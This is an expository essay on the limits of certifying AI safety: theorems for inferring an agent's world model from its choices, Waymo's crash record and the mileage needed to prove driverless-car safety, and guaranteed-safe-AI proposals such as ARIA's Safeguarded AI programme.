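Suppose that a drive from A to B on an icy road succeeds with probability P and otherwise leaves the truck at A. We offer the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

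- sound the horn, then attempt the drive 20 times, with at most k successes;
- flash the lights, then attempt the drive 20 times, with more than k successes.

After the first action, the agent can only keep making attempts, and the ice determines how many succeed, so the agent's only real decision is which outcome to bet on. If P is 0.9, the probability of more than 17 successes is 68%, so a perfect agent flashes the lights when k is 17. The probability of at most 18 successes is 61%, so it sounds the horn when k is 18. The agent's choice changes at k = 18, which gives the estimate 18/20 = 0.9. We can therefore estimate how slippery the road is from the agent's choices alone, without observing any drives.

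Real agents make mistakes. Let f be the agent's failure rate, defined so that on every goal it succeeds at least 1 − f times as often as the best possible agent. With f = 0.05, it may choose the less likely bet only if that bet is at least 95% as likely as the other. The two probabilities add up to 1, so any bet it chooses has a probability of at least 0.95/1.95, or about 49%. At the number where the agent changes its choice, the chance of at least that many successes and the chance of at most that many are therefore both at least 49%. Such a number must lie close to the average number of successes. For n attempts, this gives

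|estimate − P| ≤ √(P(1 − P)/(n(1 − f))).

Richens and colleagues write the bound in terms of a goal's depth, which is the number of subgoals to achieve in order. The depth here is 2n + 1. With P = 0.9, n = 20 and f = 0.05, the estimate is within 0.069 of the true value.

The bound tightens as n grows, even for a poor agent. With f = 0.9, an agent may make the worse bet whenever it is at least a tenth as likely as the better one, and it takes 190 attempts instead of 20 to get the same accuracy. An agent even modestly competent at very long goals must therefore have accurate knowledge of its environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent without a world model does not avoid the difficulty of learning one.

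No such result holds for agents that care only about the next step. Suppose that two roads to B are always equally slippery. An agent that always takes the first road is then optimal for the goal of being at B after one step, whether the roads are dry or icy. Its choices reveal nothing about P, and Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can guarantee learning anything about P from an agent's choices for one-step goals.

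The probabilities of rare events are also hard to recover. If the drive has a 0.001 chance of damaging the truck, the error bound for n = 20 and f = 0.05 is 0.007, so the agent may behave as if damage were impossible. Guaranteeing an estimate within 0.0005 would take goals with about 4,200 attempts each. This is a serious limit for a safety certificate, because the transitions that matter most are often the rarest.

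### The cost of knowing that an agent is competent

The theorem assumes that the agent's failure rate is at most f on the goals used. The proof needs this bound for only about n goals, not every possible goal, but establishing it for those goals is harder than it looks.

Running the agent 50 times on each of 20 goals, with 20 attempts per run, takes 20,000 drives, and 50 runs are still too few to estimate a failure rate of 5% accurately. Making the same 20,000 drives and counting the successes would give P to within about 0.01 with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. That is much better than 0.069 and requires no assumption about the agent. Estimating f is also circular, because f compares the agent with the best possible agent, whose success rate on these goals depends on P.

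The theorem establishes that an agent needs a certain amount of knowledge to reach a certain level of competence, but it is an inefficient way to measure a road. As Richens and colleagues point out, it also does not show that the agent uses that knowledge to plan.

Their experiment suggests that the method can work even when the assumption fails. They trained agents on random runs in an environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The average error of the recovered models was still low, and shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered longer goals. However, this error is only an average over transitions.

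### Agents that toss coins or cannot see

Richens and colleagues' proof covers agents that always make the same choice in the same situation and can see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions.

An agent that tosses a coin to choose between horn and lights knows nothing about the road, yet it succeeds half the time. The better bet succeeds at most all the time, so the coin-tosser's failure rate is never above one half. Cifuentes therefore requires f to be below one half. The agent must then favour the better bet whenever the difference between the two is large enough, and the observer looks for the number at which its more frequent choice changes. With c = ln(2(1 − f)/(1 − 2f)), the error is at most

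√(2cP(1 − P)/n) + 2c/(3n) + 1/n.

For P = 0.9, n = 20 and f = 0.05, this is 0.157, more than twice the bound for an agent that doesn't randomise. The observer also needs to know the agent's action probabilities or ask it each question many times.

The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, so that the truck never knows whether it is at A or B. This is because the goals have no time limit. A blind agent that moves at random will eventually attempt the drive from A often enough, so the first decision is still the only one that requires knowledge. The goals also refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve one without noticing. Cifuentes acknowledges that if the goals referred only to what the agent can see, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

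Another theorem by Cifuentes uses much simpler goals. "Exactly ten successes in 20 attempts" covers 184,756 sequences, and the agent has to be competent at goals that combine all of them. Cifuentes instead offers the agent a choice between two sequences, r successes in a row or s failures in a row. For P = 0.9, the probability of a single failure is 10%, compared with 10.9% for a run of 21 successes and 9.8% for a run of 22. A perfect agent therefore prefers the run of successes up to a length of 21 and the single failure from 22 on, which is enough to place P between 0.897 and 0.901. In general, the error shrinks in proportion to (ln n)/n, which is faster than 1/√n.

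### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, doubt that any real agent has a low failure rate on all goals. Suppose an agent succeeds at a delivery 99% as often as the best possible agent. If the goal is to make that delivery 69 times in a row, the agent succeeds less than half as often as the best one, and if the goal is 230 in a row, less than a tenth as often. An agent that falls short of the best on even one goal will therefore exceed any given failure rate below 100% on some longer goal.

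Their proof covers agents that choose from the current state and the goal, without memory, and it assumes that the agent handles each repetition as it would handle a single delivery. It implies that a single overall failure rate becomes uninformative as goals get longer, and that one weak spot can dominate that rate even if the agent never needs to go there. This does not contradict Richens and colleagues, who fix the length of the goals in advance.

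Lu and colleagues therefore certify transitions separately, using probe goals whose best possible success rate depends on only one transition probability. In the truck example, the agent can either sound the horn and then need exactly r successes in n attempts, or flash the lights and then need exactly r + 1. Getting r + 1 successes is more likely than getting r if and only if P is above (r + 1)/(n + 1). As r rises from 0 to n − 1, the agent's choices place P between two neighbouring multiples of 1/(n + 1).

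With failure rate f on these goals, each choice still gives a limit on P:

- If the agent bets on r successes, P is at most (r + 1)/(n + 1 − f(n − r)).
- If it bets on r + 1, P is at least (r + 1)(1 − f)/(n + 1 − f(r + 1)).

If the agent first bets on the lower number at r = k, the estimate is (k + 0.5)/(n + 1). For f below one half, Lu and colleagues prove that

|estimate − P| ≤ 1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2f)) + f/(1 − 2f) · P(1 − P).

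With n = 20, f = 0.05 and P = 0.9, the first term is 1/(2 × 21 × 0.9), or 0.026, and the second is 0.056 × 0.09, or 0.005, so the estimate is within about 0.03 of the true P. The agent bets on 18 successes over 17, because 18 is 1.5 times as likely. It also bets on 18 over 19, because 19 is only 0.947 times as likely as 18, just below the 0.95 threshold that a failure rate of 0.05 allows. So k is 18, the limits on P are 0.851 and 0.909, and the estimate is 18.5/21, or 0.881, which is 0.019 below the true P.

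The pseudocode in the paper's appendix stores a value of k one lower than the value in the proof. With the lower value, the estimate would be 17.5/21, or 0.833, which is wrong by 0.067, more than twice the bound. Anyone who implements the method should use the value in the proof.

The bounds compare as follows.

| n, f and P | "At most k" or "more than k" | The same, for agents that randomise | "Exactly r" or "exactly r + 1" |
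|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 0.05, 0.9 | 0.069 | 0.157 | 0.031 |
| 100, 0.05, 0.9 | 0.031 | 0.052 | 0.011 |
| 100, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.087 | 0.092 |

Exact counts give the best result for a nearly perfect agent, because the most likely count rises and falls with P. But neighbouring counts are almost equally likely, so an error-prone agent can easily choose the wrong one. The second term of the bound therefore doesn't shrink as n grows, and in the last row exact counts give the worst of the three bounds.

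### The true probability as an input

The bound holds only if the agent's failure rate on the probe goals is at most f. Lu and colleagues' algorithm checks this by collecting the agent's choices for all the probe goals, computing the limits those choices imply for the probability P, and issuing a certificate if the true P lies between them.

Someone who already has P does not need the agent to estimate it, and can calculate the estimate's error directly instead of bounding it. They learn from the certificate instead that the agent's choices agree with the real dynamics at this transition. Lu and colleagues call the procedure a scoped audit, and say that it certifies only transitions that someone can verify externally in a trusted testbed.

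They suggest that P could come from a simulator, logged data or targeted measurements, and that a high-confidence estimate could replace the exact value. The estimate's uncertainty then has to be added. After 1,000 recorded attempts, Hoeffding's 95% range for P is ±0.043, wider than the 0.03 in the example. If the testbed's road is less icy than the real one, the certificate applies only to the testbed.

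The algorithm also uses only the agent's first action for each goal. An agent that always chose the right first action and then crashed would pass, so the certificate is evidence of what the agent knows, and its driving needs a separate test.

Relying on behaviour alone, without the true P, is risky. In another theorem, Lu and colleagues show that for an agent that does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false world in which the same behaviour looks competent. For example, if a truck keeps heading for a closed bridge, its behaviour is foolish in the real world but sensible in a world where the bridge is open. Someone who assumed the truck was competent and worked backwards from its choices could end up with a model that explains everything it does but is wrong about the bridge.

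### Grid worlds and mazes

Lu and colleagues tested the method on ten agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent built its own model from 4,000 random steps and planned with it. The researchers examined 100 transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95.

With n = 100, the share of transitions that passed was 7.3% for f = 0.01 and 40.2% for f = 0.15. With n = 400 and f = 0.01, it was 3.2%. The agents' lack of data probably explains most of this. With 100 state-action pairs, 4,000 steps give about 40 observations per pair, so an agent's estimate of a probability near one half has a standard error of about 0.08. The bound for f = 0.01 and n = 100 allows an error of less than 0.008, and an estimate with that standard error would be that accurate only about 8% of the time.

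Certified transitions had much smaller errors than uncertified ones, and the difference grew with n. This was bound to happen, because the algorithm selects transitions by checking whether the agent's choices agree with the true probability. The result confirms that the selection works as intended, but it is not evidence that the method could find reliable transitions when the true probability is unknown.

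In an Atari-based environment with 100 states, the reported errors do not fit the theorem. For f = 0.01, the mean error rises from 0.028 at n = 10 to 0.053 at n = 100. At n = 100, the bound is below 0.008 for every certified transition. The averages may include uncertified transitions, or the calculation may contain a mistake. The paper nevertheless presents these results as support for its main claims.

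An experiment in a 625-cell maze shows how a developer might use such certificates. After 30,000 random steps, the researchers gave the agent two tasks. In one, it had to fetch a key and open a door, both at certified transitions. In the other, it had to fetch a pen and write on a sheet of paper, both at transitions that had failed certification. The agent reached the key and door by nearly the shortest path, but on the way to the pen and paper it kept running into walls and often got stuck in loops.

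The contrast comes from two tasks whose locations the researchers chose after seeing the certificates. The agent's model was a simple table of counts, so a map of how often the agent had visited each cell might have predicted the same failures with less work. The method would be more valuable for an agent whose training data and internal workings are unavailable, since it needs only the agent's answers. Even then, someone would have to build a maze with known probabilities in which to question the agent.

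## Evidence from systems in use

In tests on planning benchmarks, experimenters can make the world deterministic and draw the problems independently, but they can't do this on a public road. Among systems in use, driverless taxis are the best documented, because US companies must report their crashes to the federal government, and one company, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars drive.

A driverless car's crash record depends on more than how well the car predicts the movements of other road users. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors in observation, memory, planning, execution or later updates can also lead to unsafe decisions. A clean record is therefore evidence about the whole system, and a crash does not by itself show that the world model was wrong.

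### How many miles would be enough

In 2013, US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are no worse. They treat every mile as an independent trial with the same probability of failure. For 95% confidence, the number of miles is

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million,

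which is the zero-failure bound applied to miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

Even a fleet safer than human drivers could easily fail this test. A fleet with a death rate 20% below the human rate would have only a 9% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. At 80% below, the chance would be 55%. After one death, the fleet would need 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

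Kalra and Paddock also ask about more informative claims and less severe outcomes.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, after no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than human drivers, if truly 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

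The mileage in the last row would give the fleet an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement. If the fleet's death rate were only 5% lower than the human rate, it would need 215 billion miles. These figures are also based on a fixed human rate, although that rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish safety by test-driving before release.

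### What Waymo's miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is close to the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure assumes no deaths, and Waymo's record includes at least one. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was struck by another car, whose driver fled.

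The human rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count this death too. With one death in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper limit is 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, above the human rate of 1.09. Even with no deaths, the limit would have been 1.10. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in fatalities.

The evidence is much stronger for less severe crashes. The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. The ranges are calculated from the counts, assuming that crashes are independent and the human rates are exact.

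| Outcome | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The human crash rates come from police reports and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo adjusts these rates to give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) used this method for the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the traffic counts are annual averages.

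Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that human drivers do not report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. The airbag and serious-injury comparisons do not use this correction and show reductions at least as large.

### Independent checks and criticism

The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and minor scrapes, and kept the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per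 million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range of about 60% to 76%.

For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The two sources differ more by city. IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Both figures could be right because they measure different outcomes over different periods, but either alone would give a misleading picture of that city.

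IIHS president David Harkey said the current system for collecting data is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. Other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. IIHS also had to judge case by case whether a person would have reported each of the 736 crashes it examined, and it concluded that only 22% would have been reported.

In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics say that comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo responds with a study of 25 million miles, done with the insurer Swiss Re. It found 90% fewer bodily injury claims than for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than for human-driven cars overall. The age of the cars therefore seems to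 explain little of the difference, though the human drivers of the newer cars could still be drunk or distracted.

Empty cars could also explain part of the reduction in injuries, because they have no occupants to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the airbag figures show about the same reduction as the injury figures.

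According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that dashboards of totals can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents. Driving more miles will not address this criticism. If a taxi stops in a junction and delays everyone behind it, the crash rate does not change unless someone hits it.

### Software updates

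The 271.3 million miles come from many versions of Waymo's software and hardware. Waymo pools the miles because splitting them by version would leave too few crashes in each group for a reliable comparison. Pooling is a reasonable way to assess whether the service has reduced injuries so far, but it provides less evidence about the safety of future versions.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give a possible defence of pooling. If a simple safety system, such as one that stops the car, catches most of the learned software's errors, the overall failure rate might stay roughly constant as that software changes. They call this a first approximation, because an update also changes which errors the safety system has to catch.

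Without that assumption, each version needs its own safety record. To show with 95% confidence that its rate of serious-injury crashes is no higher than the human rate of 0.21 per million miles, a new version must drive about 14 million miles without such a crash. A fleet driving 200 million miles a year would cover that in under four weeks. For deaths, the same fleet would have to run the same version for more than 16 months. A company that found a dangerous fault in that time could not fix it without restarting the count.

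Waymo says it uses a separate process, rather than this argument, to decide whether a new version is ready, and afterwards checks that process against the crash record.

### Chosen routes

An operator's crash rate also depends on where it chooses to drive. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo drives, against 1.95 in Phoenix. Moving all the miles from Phoenix to San Francisco would more than triple the human crash rate without any change in skill. Waymo therefore compares its cars with local drivers, but the comparison covers only the roads and weather in its record, and none of its cities has much snow.

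In May 2026, Waymo stopped using freeways in Phoenix and other cities because it needed to improve how its cars handled construction zones. *Data* found no crash in the federal records that involved a Waymo car and freeway construction in Phoenix. The company evidently had other evidence of a problem, and acting on it was sensible. But the decision also changed the distribution of trips. During the pause, even another 100 million miles on city streets would have made the total more impressive without providing evidence about how the cars handled freeway construction.

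Waymo's safety advantage also varies by type of crash. Its cars were in 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than expected, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Driving on routes where rear-end crashes are more common could reduce the overall advantage, even if the software performs as well as before.

### One event, many cars

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left driverless taxis stalled in the streets. It violated the assumption that cars fail independently. A blackout switches off traffic lights across a district, so every car there faces the same unusual conditions at once. Cars may also share human helpers. Waymo's cars can contact a person for advice in uncommon situations, and a team large enough to handle scattered requests may be too small when hundreds arrive together.

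Suppose 800 taxis drive every day for a year without stalling. If the resulting 292,000 taxi-days were independent, we could be 95% confident that the chance of a given taxi stalling on a given day is at most about 1 in 97,000. But if taxis stall only in citywide blackouts, the record contains just 365 independent trials, one for each day. The upper limit is then about 1 in 122, and all 800 taxis may stall in the same blackout. Adding more taxis would not make the record more informative about blackouts.

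The injury figures, which average over 183 crashes, depend much less on independence than does a claim that some rare event will not happen. If injury crashes were clustered enough to double the width of the 95% range for the reduction, that range would still run only from about 77% to 87%.

The recall of driverless taxis over their behaviour around stopped school buses concerned a software fault. Cars running the same software are likely to repeat the same mistake whenever they meet the situation that triggers it, so their encounters with buses are not independent trials. The failure rate per mile also depends on how often buses stop. A fleet with the fault could drive ten million miles during the summer holidays without a failure.

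### Outcomes that depend on other people

The motorcyclist's death shows why determinism describes traffic poorly. A taxi can brake the same way twice, but the driver behind may be attentive the first time and looking at a phone the second. One safe stop therefore shows only that the people nearby reacted well enough that time.

Rear-end collisions make up 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes. The count is regardless of fault, so it includes collisions in which another driver hit the taxi. A model could predict the taxi's own movement perfectly and still fail to prevent many of these. It would also have to predict how likely the following driver is to react in time, which can change as people get used to driverless cars or learn to exploit their caution.

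### Failure rates too low to test

At 25 miles per hour, human driving results in about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. Aircraft controls have to be far more reliable. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. The average time to failure is then about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester running one copy of the system would wait 1.1 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

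Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli use data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who repeatedly tested six programs and removed the bugs they found. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 for the first bug to 0.0008 for the sixth. On Butler and Finelli's fitted line, each bug causes failures about a quarter as often as the one before, so it takes about four times as long to find. Even if this trend continued exactly, a controller that handles ten inputs a second would meet the aircraft requirement only after 23 bugs were removed, and finding the last of them would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs, that time ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

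The same objection applies when a developer of driverless cars extrapolates from how often human drivers have to take over. Zhao and colleagues consider such trends useful for planning tests but not for safety claims.

Butler and Finelli acknowledge an exception for systems that make few decisions and can be tested quickly. If a system has one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A program that sets a daily drug dose might be tested this way, but on simulated patients. The result would apply to real patients only if the simulated ones reacted to the drug, skipped doses and fell ill as real patients do. The simulation would also have to include any sensor fault that affected every reading.

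Driverless cars differ from aircraft software in another way. Infobae reports that Waymo operates about 4,000 vehicles. Driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour, a fleet of that size could cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in under four months, so that distance is now within reach. But Waymo accumulated its miles by carrying passengers, so most of the evidence from those miles did not exist when it first put the cars into service.

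### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, responded to Kalra and Paddock by suggesting counting crashes, which are more common than deaths, because seat belts and airbags will still prevent deaths in driverless cars. He read from their graph that a million miles would then be enough, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each. Thomas (2016) replied that this holds only if the driverless cars meet the same conditions as the human drivers, just as often.

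Using crashes as a substitute for deaths also requires crashes to lead to deaths about as often as they do for human drivers. Waymo's data allow a partial check. In the human benchmark, about one injury crash in 18 causes a serious injury or death. For Waymo it is three in 183, or one in 61. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten such crashes, more than three times the actual number. That overestimate is on the safe side, but the same method would underestimate serious injuries for a car that avoided minor collisions but occasionally failed to see a pedestrian at high speed.

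Young (2020) argues in *Automated Driving System Safety* that validating a target for fatal crashes in the United States or China typically takes only millions of miles. His figure for Sweden is 1.9 billion miles because human drivers there are so safe. The lower figures must depend on more than comparing a count of deaths with the average US rate. Human drivers at that rate would cover five million miles without a death about 95% of the time, so driving that far without one is little evidence that a driver is better than average.

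### Using what was known beforehand

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no prior knowledge of the car. Zhao and colleagues object that developers already have evidence from design reviews, simulations and tests of safety systems before a car reaches a public road. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, combines this evidence with the miles driven.

A full Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify. Zhao and colleagues instead have an assessor state a prior confidence θ that the car already meets an ambitious goal, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. Their method then considers every set of probabilities consistent with that confidence and uses the one least favorable to the car.

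If no deaths occur, the worst case is easy to find. A car that meets the goal only just meets it, and a car that misses the goal is only slightly worse than the limit the assessor wants to establish. Let g be the goal, p the limit and n the number of miles. The confidence that the death rate is at most p is then at least

θe^(−gn) / (θe^(−gn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

With p at the human rate and g 100 times lower, 95% confidence requires the following distances.

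| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |

The 95% here is the probability that the car is safe enough, given the prior. In Kalra and Paddock's calculation, it means a car worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record. Still, an assessor who starts with a 50% probability that the car is safe enough needs almost the same distance as their calculation requires. Prior evidence greatly reduces that distance only if it is already strong. One of Zhao's co-authors made the same point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list message of December 2025, and added that strong claims remain hard to prove.

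A single death raises the mileage an assessor needs, starting from 90% confidence, from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. Because no car can be perfect, Zhao and colleagues also set a floor on the failure rate, for example one death in 10¹⁵ miles. In the worst case, a car that meets the goal has a failure rate at this floor, where a death is almost impossible, so the death counts almost entirely as evidence that the car misses the goal. If the assessor could justify raising the floor to the goal itself, about 500 million miles would be enough. The mileage needed therefore depends heavily on how close to perfect the assessor thinks a car could be, which is very hard to judge from any record.

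The assessor also needs a basis for the prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the fraction of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that turned out to be free of dangerous faults after long use. That may be possible for a simple emergency-stop system with a long history, but few learned driving systems have been in use long enough. When the software or the environment changes, the assessor also has to state how the new failure rate relates to the old one, and the weight given to the miles already driven depends on that judgement.

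## Proposals for certification before deployment

Some researchers want developers of advanced AI to show that a system is safe before anyone relies on it, instead of gathering most of the evidence in service, as Waymo did. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a family of such approaches. A system qualifies if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

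- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The specification determines which effects the world model must cover, which soundness alone does not do. For the vaccine delivery, the specification would limit the hours spent in the heat, so the model would need a variable for temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. This requirement is demanding for a model learned from data, because a missing variable can go unnoticed.

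Each part can be stronger or weaker. Specifications range from plain-language instructions that an AI system interprets to a complete account of everything people might want. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. Dalrymple and colleagues count a guarantee as strong only if the verifier at least quantifies how much it leaves unchecked.

### Where observation enters

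Dalrymple and colleagues also grade kinds of world model by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column of the table shows what each kind would still have to take from finite data.

| Level | World model | What depends on finite observation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | Everything |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | All its predictions |
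| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, which people test against models from the scientific literature | How probable each candidate model is |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The numbers in the models, and the experts' reasons for accepting the rest |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they simplify the laws of physics correctly | The starting conditions, and the laws themselves |
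| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing |

Level 5 suits only claims about the system itself, such as "the software never commands a speed above one metre per second", which can be true in any warehouse. It doesn't suit "the robot never hits anyone", because that can't be true in every possible world. Dalrymple and colleagues place models that engineers write by hand at Level 4 or 5, which seems too high. One of their examples, an epidemic simulator, fits Level 3 better because it takes its infection rates from data and no proof connects it to physics.

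At Level 2, the learner gives each candidate model a probability and updates it as data arrive. The exact calculation is usually too hard. More computing power improves the approximations but does not add observations. An engineer who began with even odds that the untried shortcut was safe would still have even odds after a million days on the main road.

According to a footnote in the paper, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved to meet its specification for n steps in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, as in the coupling argument. The proof does not give a value for ε. For a 99% chance of success on a task of 1,000 steps, ε can be at most about 0.00001. By the zero-failure bound, establishing this with 95% confidence takes about 298,000 correct predictions in a row, on independent steps from the states that the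 policy visits. That many steps would make up 298 complete runs, and 299 runs of the finished system without a failure would support the same claim without a model.

For one fixed policy, a model supported only by a count of correct predictions saves no data. It becomes worthwhile if developers can reuse it for other policies that visit the same states, or if they have other reasons to trust it, such as well-tested physics.

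### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple launched the largest attempt to put these ideas into practice, Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. The agency hoped for guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

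*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (University of Oxford, April 2025) described nine teams' work on practical applications. One Oxford team wanted to use learning agents to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries across Great Britain's power grid. Grid operators had not adopted such agents because the agents lacked safety guarantees.

The programme then changed course twice. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit body to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed, but Dalrymple stopped the selection just before applications closed. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, he explains that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the money to software tools for writing and checking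 formal models and proofs. Dalrymple hoped for a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration.

In 2026, ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, it did so because AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Nora Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

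Neither the thesis nor the web page describes a finished system that controls a physical process under a quantitative guarantee. The web page features a project on drug supply chains. The project's team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of the processes, and it is now working with companies to build and test products.

The best demonstrations so far concern software. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which a formally verified operating-system core withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* describes a four-week project in which AI agents helped prove security properties for parts of the messaging app Signal's protocol. When the researchers ran the tool on old versions with known faults, the proofs correctly failed.

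In these cases, people had already written down the rules of the system they wanted to verify, so nobody had to infer from limited observations what each instruction in a program does. The move to cybersecurity therefore takes the programme towards problems where learning a world model matters least. ARIA's stated reasons for the move are urgency and speed, and Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices. For scientific models, such as those of climate and epidemics, she suggests that the aim may have to shift from correctness to consistency, though a consistent model can still be inaccurate.

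### A proof about the model

Critics' most basic objection is that a proof covers a model of the world, not the world itself. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally checked the logic of a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars. That check could rule out design errors, but not a defective transistor or anything else that might go wrong during the landing. A proof may also not match the machine in use, for example because a robot's brakes have worn since the proof was written. Ammann acknowledges that anyone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to their system.

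Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a model can include uncertainty about itself, and that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. They add that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it by other means. This claim is too strong if a small failure rate is acceptable. Waymo's driving record puts an upper bound on its rate of injury crashes without a model of the surrounding drivers, but gathering that record took many miles on public roads.

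They also argue that if an AI system could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then accurate enough models must be possible. Richens and colleagues' theorem gives this some support, since an agent that is competent at goals requiring many steps must know its environment well. However, a dangerous agent needs to know only one way to cause harm, while a safety proof has to cover all of them. The agent's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can audit.

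A second objection is that prediction also requires knowing the starting conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in another footnote that even a perfect theory of physics can't predict whether a molecule is toxic without detailed facts about human cells. Such facts are very hard to collect. When scientists at Google mapped one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

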